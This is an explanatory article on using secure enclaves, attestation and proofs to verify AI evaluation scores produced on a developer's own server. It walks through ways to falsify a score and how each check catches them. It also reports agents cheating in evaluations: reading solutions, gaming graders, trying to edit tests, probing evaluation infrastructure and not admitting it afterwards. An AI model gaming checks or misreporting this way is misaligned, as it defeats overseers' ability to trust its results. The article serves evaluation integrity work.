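# Secure enclaves and proofs of computation for AI evaluations run on the scored party's machine

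## What can a scored party change when it controls the machine?

An AI evaluation is a test that gives an AI system a score, such as the share of programming problems it solves or how often it complies with dangerous requests. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, customers compare them, and some regulations now call for audits that draw on them. A program sends test items to the model, collects and grades the answers, and reports the score. Readers assume that the program ran as described, but it often ran on a computer belonging to the organisation whose model was being tested.

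Secure enclaves and proofs of computation let an outsider check a score produced on the scored party's machine without trusting that party. An enclave is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine. A proof of computation is a mathematical certificate that a stated program gave a stated output.

The scored party is the developer, contestant or AI agent whose performance the evaluation measures. The host is the machine that runs the evaluation, including its operating system and its hypervisor (the software layer that runs virtual machines). Whoever administers the machine controls the host. The evaluation instrument is everything that determines the score: the test items, the reference answers, the harness that feeds items to the model, the grader, and the code that aggregates and reports the results. *Towards Best Practices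 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument.

### How 74% becomes 82%

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark of 1,000 questions on its own server and reports a score of 82%, but the model answers only 740 questions correctly. The server's administrator could add the extra eight percentage points at any stage of the evaluation.

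The administrator can replace 80 of the 260 questions that the model fails with easier ones, or keep the questions and edit 80 reference answers to match what the model wrote. The administrator also controls which system runs at the address where the harness sends its questions, and can substitute a larger model, a copy trained on the reference answers, or the advertised model with a search engine attached. At the grading stage, the administrator can have 80 wrong answers marked right. If the grader is a language model, adding a sentence to its instructions may be enough to make it lenient.

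A subtler method is to change how the results are aggregated. If the code drops 98 of the failed questions as "invalid", the model has 740 correct answers out of 902, or 82.0%, and every remaining line of the record is true. Finally, the administrator can skip all of this and type the score they want into the report. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) starts from the possibility that a dishonest provider can make up the model's outputs, or only the summary statistic.

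The scored party can do all of this without making a lasting change to a file. An operating system can read and write the memory of the programs it runs, so the administrator can alter a count while the harness is running without changing its files on disk. An auditor who inspects the files before and after the run will find no sign of the tampering.

The administrator can also inflate the score without falsifying anything, by running the benchmark ten times and reporting the best result. For a true score of 74% on 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single run is at most 1.4 points, so the best of ten would gain about two points on average. That is well short of eight points, but it could decide a close ranking.

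### Why a log made on the host proves little

A scored party that controls the machine can edit the evaluation log before handing it over, because the log is an ordinary file. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by default writes its log to a folder on the machine that runs the evaluation. According to UK AISI, the log lists each sample with its input, the model's output, the target answer and the score, followed by the aggregate results. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that anyone with the log can grade it again with a different grader and overwrite the old scores, and UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that excludes samples of a finished log from its metrics. Evaluators need these functions because graders have bugs and some samples are invalid.

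If the questions are public, a full log still lets a reader regrade the 1,000 answers and catch a lenient grader or 98 missing questions. But the reader cannot establish where the answers came from, so regrading would not reveal that the administrator had pasted in 820 answers from the answer key.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme in which the logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. The logging machine authenticates each entry with the current key, computes the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot run the function backwards, so the trusted machine will detect any change to the first 500 entries when it checks the log. The scheme does not protect later entries, and Schneier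 and Kelsey argue that no scheme could, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

The developer in the example has more control than that attacker because it administers the server before the first question goes out, so there are no earlier, trustworthy log entries to protect. Streaming each entry to an outside computer as the harness writes it would prevent the developer from later deleting 98 failures, but the developer could still send false entries.

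### Hash, signature, nonce, commitment

Almost every proposal for trustworthy evaluation uses some of the same four cryptographic tools. Each can establish only a narrow fact about the 82%, and it is easy to assume that they prove more.

A *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. If the benchmark's publisher releases the hash of the 1,000-question file, anyone with a copy can recompute the hash and see whether even a comma differs. This verifies their own copy, but it doesn't establish which file the developer's harness read.

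A signer computes a *digital signature* from a document and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document. If the developer signs a report of 82%, a customer can be sure that the report came from the developer and that nobody changed the figure on the way. The developer will also find it hard to disown the claim later, which may matter to a court. But the signature is valid even if the score is false. Having the harness sign automatically doesn't solve this while the key is on the developer's server, because the administrator can use the key to sign any text or give the harness a false number to sign.

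A *nonce* is a random number used only once. If a regulator worries that the developer will reuse last year's report, it can pick a fresh nonce and ask for a signed report that includes it. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the developer must have made the signature after receiving it. This shows that the signature is recent, but the evaluation described in the report may be a year old or may never have happened.

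A *commitment* fixes a value that its owner is not yet ready to reveal. A common method is to append a long random string to the file, hash the two together and publish the hash. The random string prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the contents against the hash. The owner can't later substitute a different file, because it wouldn't match the published hash. In the example, the evaluator could commit to the questions and reference answers, and the developer to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), before either has seen the other's file. Opening the commitments would then reveal whether either side had swapped its file.

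A developer that uses all four sends the regulator a signed report containing the regulator's nonce, the committed hashes of the weights, questions and grader, and the score of 82%. Every check passes even if the developer typed in the score by hand, because nothing in the report ties the score to the hashes in a way that the host's administrator cannot fake.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to link a score to the model that produced it. The enclave issues an attestation, a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to the result. The signing key belongs to the hardware vendor, not the developer. South and colleagues make the link with a mathematical proof that the model with a given hash produced the scored outputs.

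### Writing, reading and behaving differently

Every step the administrator took to raise the score from 74% to 82% falsified the measurement or its record by interfering with the instrument, its inputs or its output. We call this "writing to the instrument". A score can also mislead when nobody writes to the instrument, and enclaves and proofs help much less in those cases.

The scored party can read the questions in advance and train the model on them. If the model then answers 820 of 1,000 questions correctly, the grader can count the answers properly and 82% will still be a poor estimate of the model's ability. Such leaks are hard to rule out when the scored party controls the host. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that outside evaluators commonly reach a proprietary model through an interface that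 the developer operates, and that the developer could in principle record every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify the promise. The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

NIST has since started its own programme to test models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026. An enclave can help keep questions secret during a run, because they can enter it in encrypted form, but it cannot protect questions that leaked before the run.

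The scored party can also make the system behave differently under test. Volkswagen fitted certain cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from inputs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer would not need such detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system. It can show evaluators one version of the model and customers another. South and colleagues describe a vendor that tunes a model for safety, reports the safety results, and then serves the untuned model because it performs better.

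A commitment can expose that kind of substitution, as long as someone keeps checking after the evaluation that the committed weights produce the answers customers receive. A single model that recognises tests and adapts to them is a harder problem, because its weights never change and each answer it gives under test is authentic.

### An organisation with a server, an agent in a sandbox

The scored party can also be an AI agent, rather than an organisation that owns the host. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. In a typical agent evaluation, the evaluator owns the host and confines the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine. The agent can affect the instrument only through what the evaluator has left within its reach.

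Agents sometimes use their control of the machine to cheat. Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to search the centre's old evaluation transcripts for cheating and confirmed the successful cases by hand. They describe two kinds: solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automated scorer without doing the task as intended. The share of transcripts in which cheating led to a success ranged from at least 0.1%, for one type of cheating on a software-repair benchmark, to at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark of security vulnerabilities.

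Solution contamination requires only reading the solution, not changing the evaluation. In the successful cases of grader gaming that CAISI describes, the scoring code was not changed either. It ran as written and accepted something its developers had not foreseen, so an enclave would have correctly attested to the same flawed grader.

NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that some agents tried to change the tests but never succeeded, because the scoring system restored the test files before grading. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites other cases from the evaluation organisation METR, which saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code and by exploiting other loopholes.

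More capable models still cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, where a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI believes that no cheating went undetected in its published results, but warns that its detection methods may become less effective as models improve.

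An evaluator can rely on ordinary precautions against an agent. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends keeping agents from editing anything the scoring uses, adding checks that the agent does not know about, limiting internet access and reviewing transcripts. For the same reasons, the evaluator should run the grader where the agent cannot reach it. All these measures assume that the evaluator administers the host. An organisation that owns the host can reopen the sandbox, look up the hidden checks and rewrite the transcript before anyone reviews it, so a score from its server calls for an enclave or a proof. When a developer tests its own agent on its own server, the agent needs a sandbox and the developer's report needs evidence that the developer could not have fabricated.

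None of the figures from NIST or UK AISI covers organisations that falsified scores on their own machines. Such cases would be hard to count, because a careful forgery leaves a log that looks like one from an honest run. The argument for guarding against falsification rests on opportunity, motive and precedents such as Volkswagen's.

If the evaluation has to stay on the scored party's machine, there are two ways to protect it. The first is to run the evaluation inside an enclave, in memory that the machine's administrator can neither read nor alter. The enclave attests to outsiders which code it holds. The second leaves the administrator free to interfere but makes any interference detectable from the result. For example, a developer that reports a score of 82% on 1,000 questions must also supply a proof that a verifier can check on a different computer. Except with negligible probability,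 the check will fail unless the model, questions and grader the developer committed to yield 820 correct answers.

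## How does an enclave prove what code it is running?

An enclave's processor uses encryption and access checks to keep the server's administrator away from the harness, the grader and the running counts. Outsiders also need evidence of which harness and grader ran, because a developer could otherwise run doctored code and claim to have used an enclave. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a signed report that includes a hash of the enclave's software, called the code measurement. The signature can be traced back to the chip maker or cloud operator.

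### Keeping the administrator out of memory

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and write all the memory of its virtual machines. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an introduction to AMD's enclave technology SEV-SNP, explains that with SEV-SNP the hypervisor still controls which virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but can't read or modify what that memory holds.

An administrator who copies the machine's memory gets ciphertext, because an engine in each of the processor's memory controllers encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Each protected virtual machine gets its own random key when it boots, and the key stays in hardware registers that software cannot read.

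Encryption alone does not stop an administrator who lacks the key from changing what is in memory. Suppose the harness counts wrong answers in memory and computes the score from that count at the end. Before the first question, the administrator copies the encrypted page that holds the count. When the model has failed 80 questions, the administrator writes the old page back. The processor decrypts it as usual, the count returns to zero, and the harness finishes with 180 failures instead of 260, for a score of 82%. AMD (2020) designed SEV-SNP to prevent this kind of replay. Under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine that reads a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

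The processor enforces the rule with a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory. After translating an address, the processor looks up the page's owner and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a protected virtual machine. The hypervisor also controls address translation, so it could try to map the same address to a different physical page. The virtual machine therefore has to accept each page once before using it, with an instruction that only it can execute. A substituted page has not been accepted, so accessing it causes an error. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that these protections reduce performance by about 4% on a standard processor benchmark and 2% on Java server benchmarks.

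Intel's equivalent, TDX, relies more on software. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes a combination of processors with encryption and isolation functions and the TDX Module, a program that Intel signs and the processor attests. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a protected virtual machine or give it memory, and only the module and the virtual machine can read or write its private pages.

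Under either design, the host can still switch an enclave off. A protected virtual machine also reaches the network and disks through shared memory pages that the hypervisor can read, so the software inside has to encrypt whatever it sends. AMD's threat model excludes attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running, and a developer that keeps the server in its own building is well placed to attempt them.

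### SGX, confidential virtual machines and Nitro

Enclaves differ in how much software they hold. Intel's older SGX protects a single process and leaves the operating system outside. Early versions of SGX had little memory and required purpose-built software, as Gloria Z (2026) recounts in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and runs ordinary programs. An evaluator can therefore move an existing harness, with its Python libraries and model server, into the virtual machine with few changes.

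The convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. Under SEV-SNP, this includes the processor, a security processor on the same chip with its firmware, and everything inside the virtual machine. It excludes the host's BIOS, hypervisor and device drivers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, their report on a trial of enclaves for AI evaluation, that a flaw in any trusted layer can undo the protection. For instance, if the virtual machine runs a remote login service, an administrator can log in after the attestation and edit the grader. Enclave images therefore leave out support for remote login, keyboard and screen.

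The hardware maker's part of the trusted computing base grows too. Google engineers, working with Intel, reviewed a version of the TDX Module that can move a running virtual machine between servers and run one virtual machine inside another. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version had 34,862 more lines of code than the first. The engineers found a flaw that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine, and four others that could leak the module's confidential memory.

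Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Nitro Enclaves, which require trusting the cloud operator. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used them in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to attest that an AI agent's safety filter had run. They assume that AWS's hypervisor measures the code correctly and protects the keys, and the chain of certificates ends at AWS. Trusting AWS is reasonable when the scored party is a start-up that rents its servers from AWS, because the start-up doesn't control the hypervisor. But if Amazon were testing its own model, the scored party would be signing the attestation.

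Users of an AMD or Intel chip in a public cloud may still have to trust the cloud operator. In *SoK*, a systematic review of the leading cloud providers' confidential virtual machines, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) found that all the providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software and that some intervened in the standard attestation process.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

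Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The key that signs attestations is called the attestation key, and anyone who extracts it can forge them. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a description of remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, discusses how keys are set up in the factory. If the manufacturer generates a key outside the chip, it has to guard that key throughout manufacturing. If the chip generates the key itself, the secret never needs to leave the chip, but the manufacturer must still make sure it certifies the right public key.

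AMD's chips sign attestation reports with a key computed from the chip's secret and the versions of its firmware. On Intel's chips, a small SGX enclave holds the attestation key, so the older process-enclave technology signs reports for the newer confidential virtual machines. A platform-specific key certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the platform-specific key.

When the virtual machine boots, each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it. In the example from *RFC 9334*, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel. A malicious kernel could give a false hash for itself, but the bootloader records the true one before the kernel runs.

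The kernel can't erase the record, because software can only extend the register that holds it. If the register contains the value *r* and the next component has the hash *h*, the new value is

*r′* = H(*r* ‖ *h*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Only the right components in the right order lead to a given final value, and no later component can reverse the calculation. TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial firmware and configuration and four more that software can extend afterwards. By Eisoldt and colleagues' account, these four typically record firmware data, the kernel, the boot parameters and events after boot.

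It is easy to leave something out of this chain. On SEV-SNP, the initial measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so the developer can run any operating system and grader and still get a genuine report. Eisoldt and colleagues describe a remedy in which the firmware image contains a table of hashes for the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. The firmware checks each component against the table at startup. Because the table is part of the firmware image, the initial measurement depends on all three.

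The image's builder has to extend the chain in the same way to the grader and its settings. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, puts a commitment to its configuration file on the kernel's command line, and the first program to run after boot enforces that file. Gloria Z considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail, and lists feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments among the things builders forget. In the 1,000-question example, an unmeasured setting that makes the harness drop "invalid" samples would be enough to raise the score from 74% to 82%. If the model's weights arrive after boot, the measured program has to hash them as they load and include that hash in its signed result.

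Software inside the enclave can then request a report containing the code measurement, the firmware version numbers, and 64 bytes of the requesting program's choice. On AMD's chips, the security processor signs the report. On Intel's, the TDX Module writes the report, and the small SGX enclave checks that the report came from the same machine before signing it.

### The checks on the receiving end

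*RFC 9334* defines the roles in this exchange. The attester, here the enclave on the developer's server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against reference values, such as the expected code measurement, and against the manufacturer's certificates. The relying party acts on the result. A regulator deciding whether to believe the 82% is a relying party, and it can also run the verifier itself.

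The verifier sends a fresh nonce, which the enclave copies into the report's 64 free bytes. When the report comes back, the verifier checks its signature and follows the chain of certificates up to one it already trusts. On AMD's chips, AMD's root key signs the certificate for an intermediate AMD key, which signs the certificate for the attestation key. The verifier then checks that the nonce matches the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the code measurement equals the expected value.

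A nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues caution that the values in a report can be much older. A report signed this morning may contain values recorded when the enclave booted three weeks ago, which would not reflect any later changes to its memory.

Secrets should enter the enclave only after every check has passed, so that a doctored enclave never receives them. An evaluator would then send the test questions and reference answers, and a model's owner would send the key that decrypts the weights. Gloria Z warns against designs that load weights or user data first and verify later, because the data then sits in a machine whose software nobody has checked.

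Each chip maker has its own report format, so many relying parties leave the checking to a verification service. The attester can send its evidence to the service and pass the signed result to the relying party, which *RFC 9334* compares to showing a passport. Or the relying party can forward the evidence to the service itself, as an employer does with a background check. Both arrangements require the relying party to trust the service. Swidowski and colleagues mention services from Intel and Google, and insist that customers remain responsible for the decision.

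An enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the scored party, but that need can return if the scored party's own services verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind model on Google's cloud and used Google's services to sign and verify the report. They acknowledge that this increased the trust placed in Google. Checking the chip maker's signature independently would be worth the extra work for an outsider who doubts Google's score.

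### Why the enclave's own key must be in the report

Suppose the developer runs an honest enclave on one machine and a doctored harness on another. The regulator connects to the developer's address and sends a nonce. The host passes the nonce to the honest enclave and returns the enclave's genuine report, which has the right code measurement and passes every check. The regulator then sends its questions over the same connection. The host passes them to the doctored harness, which the report did not describe, and the harness returns 82%.

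To prevent this, the enclave generates a fresh pair of keys at boot and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It puts a 32-byte hash of the public key into the 64 free bytes, which leaves room for a 32-byte nonce. The regulator encrypts its questions to that public key and accepts only a score signed with the matching private key. The host can still relay the traffic, but it can't read the questions or sign a different score. AMD describes using this exchange to verify a virtual machine before sending it a disk's decryption key.

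Key binding works only if the program in the enclave puts nothing into the free bytes except the hash of a key it generated itself. If it requested reports over any text a visitor submitted, the host could submit the hash of its own key and get back a genuine report containing that hash. The regulator has to confirm from the source code that the program follows this rule.

The same field can also tie a result to the code that produced it. Jin and colleagues fill it with a hash of the user's input and the agent's response, and the published program guarantees that the hash is of the real input and response. A harness could insert a hash of the final score and the graded answers in the same way. Someone who received the report months later could then check the score, even if they weren't connected during the run.

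### Matching a hash to source code

If the developer supplies both the enclave's software and its expected hash, a match shows only that the developer ran the software it chose. The regulator needs to connect the hash to source code that it or someone it trusts has read.

Compiling the same source code twice often yields two slightly different files, for example because the tools record the time. A reproducible build removes such differences and fixes every compiler, library and script by its hash, so everyone who builds the program gets the same file and therefore the same code measurement. The regulator can rebuild the harness and compute the expected measurement itself, or have an auditor do it. Trask and colleagues note that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

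Full reproducibility is still unusual, and Gloria Z expects it to be especially hard for the complex and often proprietary software that runs large models. A common fallback is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement of which source produced which file, but this adds another party to trust. The evaluation on Google's cloud used an operating system whose source code and expected measurements Google publishes, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because the process takes private signing keys as an input. Part of the software that ran the model was also proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it.

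The processor's microcode and the security processor's firmware run beneath the software that anyone can rebuild, and both remain closed. Intel's TDX also depends on MCHECK, a component that verifies the platform's configuration. Swidowski and colleagues describe it as undocumented, closed-source and complex. Although they were working with Intel, they left it out of their review because they did not have MCHECK's source code.

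Trask and colleagues find this acceptable for their purpose. An evaluator already relies on the chip maker for the signature, and a verifier can reject old firmware. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't give one customer a special version. These arguments are good against a dishonest operator but much weaker against a chip maker that cheats, or that a government compels to cheat. Gloria Z, who is considering treaties between states, thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that hardware is hard to audit.

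### Adding a GPU to the chain

A large model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory that the CPU's memory encryption does not cover. An administrator who could write to that memory could change the model's weights or answers without disturbing the harness and grader in their enclave.

NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode to prevent this, with its own attestation chain. As Gloria Z describes it, each GPU has a unique identity from which an attestation key is derived, and a protected component on the chip measures the firmware. A boot program in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's report. The CPU and GPU can then encrypt the traffic between them, and the virtual machine can include the GPU's report with its own when someone requests an attestation. Trask and colleagues combined a TDX virtual machine with one H100 in this way.

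*RFC 9334* covers such composite devices. Its example is a large network router in which each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot collects all of it and sends it to the verifier. The CPU enclave has the main slot's role, so in the RFC's terms it would be the lead attester.

The GPU's report is of little use unless the CPU enclave is secure. The report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but the code on the CPU controls which weights are loaded, which questions are sent and what happens to the answers. Anyone who breaks the CPU enclave can therefore falsify the score even if every GPU is sound. The CPU code is also responsible for verifying the GPU. If the boot program skipped this check, the hypervisor could attach a GPU with its protection switched off, and the harness would still send it the weights and questions. The regulator knows that the check happened because the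 code measurement covers the boot program. The boot program must also make sure that the report comes from the GPU at the other end of the encrypted link and was not relayed from a genuine H100 in another rack.

### One good report and three bad ones

Suppose the regulator has rebuilt the harness and grader from source and obtained the code measurement 7c1e (real measurements are much longer). The regulator requires firmware version 9 or later and has chosen the nonce b482 for this session. The table compares an honest run with three attempts to deceive the regulator.

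| Check | Expected | Honest run | Changed grader | Replayed report | Outdated firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | valid | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| Nonce | b482 | b482 | b482 | **3d90** | b482 |
| Firmware version | 9 or later | 9 | 9 | 9 | **7** |
| Code measurement | 7c1e | 7c1e | **e05b** | 7c1e | 7c1e |

In the first attempt, the developer has edited one line so that the grader accepts any response that contains the reference answer. A model that lists all the options would get full marks. The edited file has a different hash, which changes every later value of the register, and the measurement comes out as e05b. The signature is valid because the processor has correctly measured the edited grader.

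The replayed report comes from an honest run last spring. Its software and firmware are fine, but it contains the nonce from that session. In the last attempt, the developer runs the honest harness on a server whose old firmware has a known flaw that lets the hypervisor write to the enclave's memory. The harness could start with the correct measurement and still produce a false score.

If the developer overwrote the offending entry by hand, for example changing e05b to 7c1e, the signature would no longer match the report. AMD also guards against old firmware that gives a false version number. The signing key depends on the firmware version through one-way functions, so version 7 can't compute version 9's key.

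Jin and colleagues tried similar tampering on their own system. The code measurement caught all 10 changes to a line of the safety filter, the signature caught all 100 changes to a byte of the attestation, and the hash of the response caught all 100 changes to the agent's response. These trials confirm that the checks work against simple tampering, but they did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

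The firmware check can only exclude flaws that the regulator knows about. Intel gives each trusted component a security version number and raises it after a fix, so that a verifier can reject older versions. The flaws that Swidowski and colleagues found were in the latest production release of the TDX Module when they reviewed it in mid-2025. Intel says it has fixed them from versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 onwards, depending on the platform. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers. But a regulator that required the newest module that summer would have accepted a version with a flaw that let the host take over the enclave, and all four checks in the table would have passed.

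## How have enclaves been used to run AI evaluations?

Several research groups have built enclaves that sign a score together with hashes of the model and questions used to produce it. In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test one of its proprietary models in an enclave.

### Signing a score with its model and questions

Developers often publish scores in a model card, a short document that covers a model's intended use, training and test results. Readers have to take the contents on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, proposed filling in the card from inside an enclave. For an accuracy score, the enclave loads a model *M* and a test set *D* of *N* questions *x* with reference answers *y*, and computes

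*A* = (1/*N*) · #{(*x*, *y*) in *D* : *M*(*x*) = *y*},

the share of questions that the model answers correctly. It then signs the hashes H(*M*) and H(*D*) and the score *A* as a unit.

If the developer in the 1,000-question example edits 80 reference answers before the run, H(*D*) will differ from the hash the benchmark's publisher released, and any reader can see the mismatch. H(*M*) is less useful at first, because nobody outside the company knows what the hash of the weights should be. It becomes useful if the developer committed to the weights beforehand, or if a later attestation contains the same hash.

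The host still controls the disk that holds these files. If the enclave hashed the question file and then read it again for the test, the host could swap the file between the two reads. Duddu and colleagues' software prevents this by reading each file into protected memory and hashing it in the same pass. Their verifier also keeps a list of which claims to accept from each code measurement, so it would reject an accuracy score from an enclave built to report the share of women in a training set.

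Duddu and colleagues used SGX and small models of up to 14.7 million parameters. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a TDX virtual machine and an H100. Its signed record of an evaluation also covers the GPU's attestation and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes. A different tokenizer would give the same weights different input, which could change the score.

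Language models also bring datasets that are too large for protected memory. The program leaves such a dataset on the host's disk and fetches records as it needs them, often in random order, and the host can alter a record at any time before the program fetches it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record *d*ᵢ together with its position *i* when the program reads it, and multiply the results:

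MSH(*D*) = ∏ h(*d*ᵢ ‖ *i*).

Here h maps each record and its position to an element of a large finite field. The product of these elements is the same whatever order the program reads the records in. Including the position prevents the host from swapping two records, such as returning record 7 when the program asks for record 12 and vice versa, because the swap would otherwise leave the product unchanged.

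This protection can add hours to a run. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but computing statistics over BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, took 577 minutes with record-by-record hashing and 332 minutes without it. They give the difference as 42.5% of the longer time, which is 74% of the shorter one. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing it once added only a few seconds to a run of more than five and a half hours. A file of 1,000 questions fits in memory easily, so most evaluators would face the smaller overhead. Neither figure includes the overhead of the confidential virtual machine itself, because the comparison runs used one too.

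### When the auditor and the developer both have secrets

A developer could operate either system alone, using public test questions. An outside auditor often wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train on them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed might have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by evaluating those models. The survey counted about 4.7 million potentially leaked samples from 263 benchmarks. The developer, in turn, doesn't want the auditor to copy its weights.

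Rajore and colleagues sort the arrangements by whom the parties have to trust. If the auditor sends its questions to the developer's interface, it has to trust the developer not to keep them. If the developer hands over the weights so that the auditor can run the test on its own machine, the developer has to trust the auditor. Both can instead trust a third party with the questions and the weights. An enclave replaces the third party, and both sides then have to trust the enclave's hardware and software.

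The Attestable Audits protocol from Schnabl and colleagues sets out how such an evaluation could work:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and dataset.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image, generates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation and uploads the model's weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the audit code and questions.
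4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, so that neither a malicious model nor malicious audit code can interfere with the software that hashes and signs.
5. The enclave signs the hashes of the model, audit code and dataset along with the result, sends everything to a public log, and shuts down.

In its last step, the printed pseudocode passes the hashes of the model and the audit to the attestation function but leaves out the result, which it publishes separately. If a programmer followed it literally, the attestation would be genuine but would not cover the score, so a host relaying the result could change 74% to 82% and the attestation would still be valid. Schnabl and colleagues' text describes an attestation that covers the result, so the omission looks like a mistake. It is easy to fix, but an auditor reviewing an implementation should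 check for it.

After the audit, customers can check that they are talking to the audited model. The developer serves the model from another enclave, which downloads the attestations from the public log, hashes the weights it receives, and stops if the hash doesn't match the attested one. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. The developer therefore couldn't report results for a safety-tuned model and serve these customers the untuned one. If the audited model gives a dangerous answer, the customer can also show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

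The full model may be too big for the audit enclave, so Schnabl and colleagues add an optional step in which an enclave quantises the weights (stores each number with fewer bits) and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed models. The researchers treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full one. But the signed statement proves only that the compressed model came from the full one. Whether they get similar scores has to be tested, and the answer may vary by benchmark.

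### What the enclave cost, and what the missing GPU cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They compressed it to 4 bits per parameter and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summarisation and toxic output. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary CPUs and a 16-bit version on a GPU. The accuracy column gives results on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark.

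| Set-up | Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Plain CPU, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Plain CPU, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself doesn't seem to have lowered the accuracy. One plain CPU run scored slightly higher than the enclave run and the other slightly lower, and with 500 questions the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these differences to randomness in how the model generates words. They attribute the gap between the enclave and the GPU to compression and a different context size (the amount of text the model can process at once).

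Part of that gap may also come from how they counted answers the grader could not parse. Excluding those answers raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. The text gives a second figure for the GPU, 54.6%, without explaining it. If this figure counts unparsable answers as wrong, as the enclave's 51.4% does, the true gap is about three points. On the toxicity benchmark, the enclave and GPU models produced toxic output at nearly the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%.

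Running the model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. They give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but according to their table, that ratio is for the plain four-core CPU, which cost $2.61.

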